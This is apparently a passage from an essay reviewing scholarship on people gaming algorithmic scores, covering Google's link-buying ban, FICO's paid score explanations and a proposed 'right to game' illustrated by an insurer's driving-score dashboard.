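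Google forbids site owners to buy links to rank higher, yet it sells advertisements at the top of its results pages, which gives some grounds for suspecting that the ban serves its own interests. But searchers also have reason to want the ban, since they gain nothing from organic results that are secretly for sale, and a rule can be good even if it serves the company that made it. News articles and published guidelines are also better evidence of how companies and journalists justify the rules than of why the companies adopted them.

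Cofone and Strandburg share this suspicion, but more cautiously. Gaming is a real problem for a company with a weak proxy, but it is also a convenient excuse for hiding how weak the proxy is. The company could often spend money on a better proxy instead. This complaint seems more useful than the general one about profit because it suggests something to check.

The researchers' proposal to democratize the rules also leaves out searchers, who bear much of the harm from bad results. People who sell links would get a say because they make online content too, and they would presumably vote for looser rules.

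### Designing scores and selling advice

Kozlowska extends Ziewitz's argument into questions for people who build machine-learning systems. She asks whether a product might create a new industry, as Google's search engine did with SEO, and how unevenly the ethical work will fall on different people. She also asks how developers will find out about manipulation, and what fair penalties and appeals would look like. These last questions are the most practical, because a small shop that loses its customers overnight needs to know what it did wrong and whom to ask for a review.

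She also suggests that some manipulation may be resistance to an unequal relationship. That may describe Savage's readers better than it describes J.C. Penney. Developers would need some way to tell resistance from other manipulation, because a link seller could easily claim to be resisting too.

A company can also profit from people's wish to score better on its own measure. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, call this "gaming-the-system-as-a-service." Their main example is the FICO score, which American lenders use to predict whether someone will repay a debt. The company behind the score sells reports that explain it, at $19.95 for one credit bureau or $59.85 for all three. Payment history counts for 35 percent of the score, the amount owed for 30 percent, the length of the credit history for 15 percent, and new credit and the mix of credit for 10 percent each. Customers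 can also simulate how 24 actions might affect their scores.

Sax and Wang worry that a company with such a product has a reason to keep its system obscure, since nobody would pay to have an obvious system explained. They also object that people with money can buy an advantage, and that transparency is sold when it should be a right. Their other example is Tinder Concierge, a coaching service that Tinder announced in 2020 at $20 to $50 a month but never launched as advertised.

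Much of what FICO's customers learn to do, though, isn't gaming by Cofone and Strandburg's test. Someone who reads the report and starts paying bills on time has become a better borrower. This strengthens the fairness objection, because the company is charging people for information that could help them become more creditworthy. SEO differs because Google gives away its general advice and independent consultants sell the rest. The consultants therefore have more to gain from a confusing search engine than Google does from selling explanations of how it works.

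Van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems* (2026), goes further and proposes that people should be allowed to game certain systems. The proposal is a thought experiment, and no one could enforce such a right today. The right would apply when a decision has serious consequences, the system scores or classifies individuals, and the public has an interest in fairness. It would not apply if the company's secrecy protected innovation rather than hiding inequality.

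Van den Boom imagines a driver whose insurer sets her premium with a device that records her driving. A dashboard shows her that hard braking makes up 35 percent of her risk score and driving between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. another 25 percent. She can test changes and see that halving her hard braking would cut her premium by 15 percent. She also sees a warning that the insurer treats one industrial area as high-risk, which may be unfair to people who live or work there, and can ask for a review.

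Most of this right to game is transparency, though the name is more provocative. A driver who brakes more gently because of the dashboard is probably safer, which should also benefit the insurer. Van den Boom accepts that the right would need limits, since people who knew the claim amount that triggers an investigation could inflate their claims to just below it.

The case for such a right is weaker in search, because a website can only move up a page of results by pushing another one down, whereas a driver can lower her premium without directly raising anyone else's. The person searching, who has no part in the dispute between the site owner and Google, may also end up with a worse answer.
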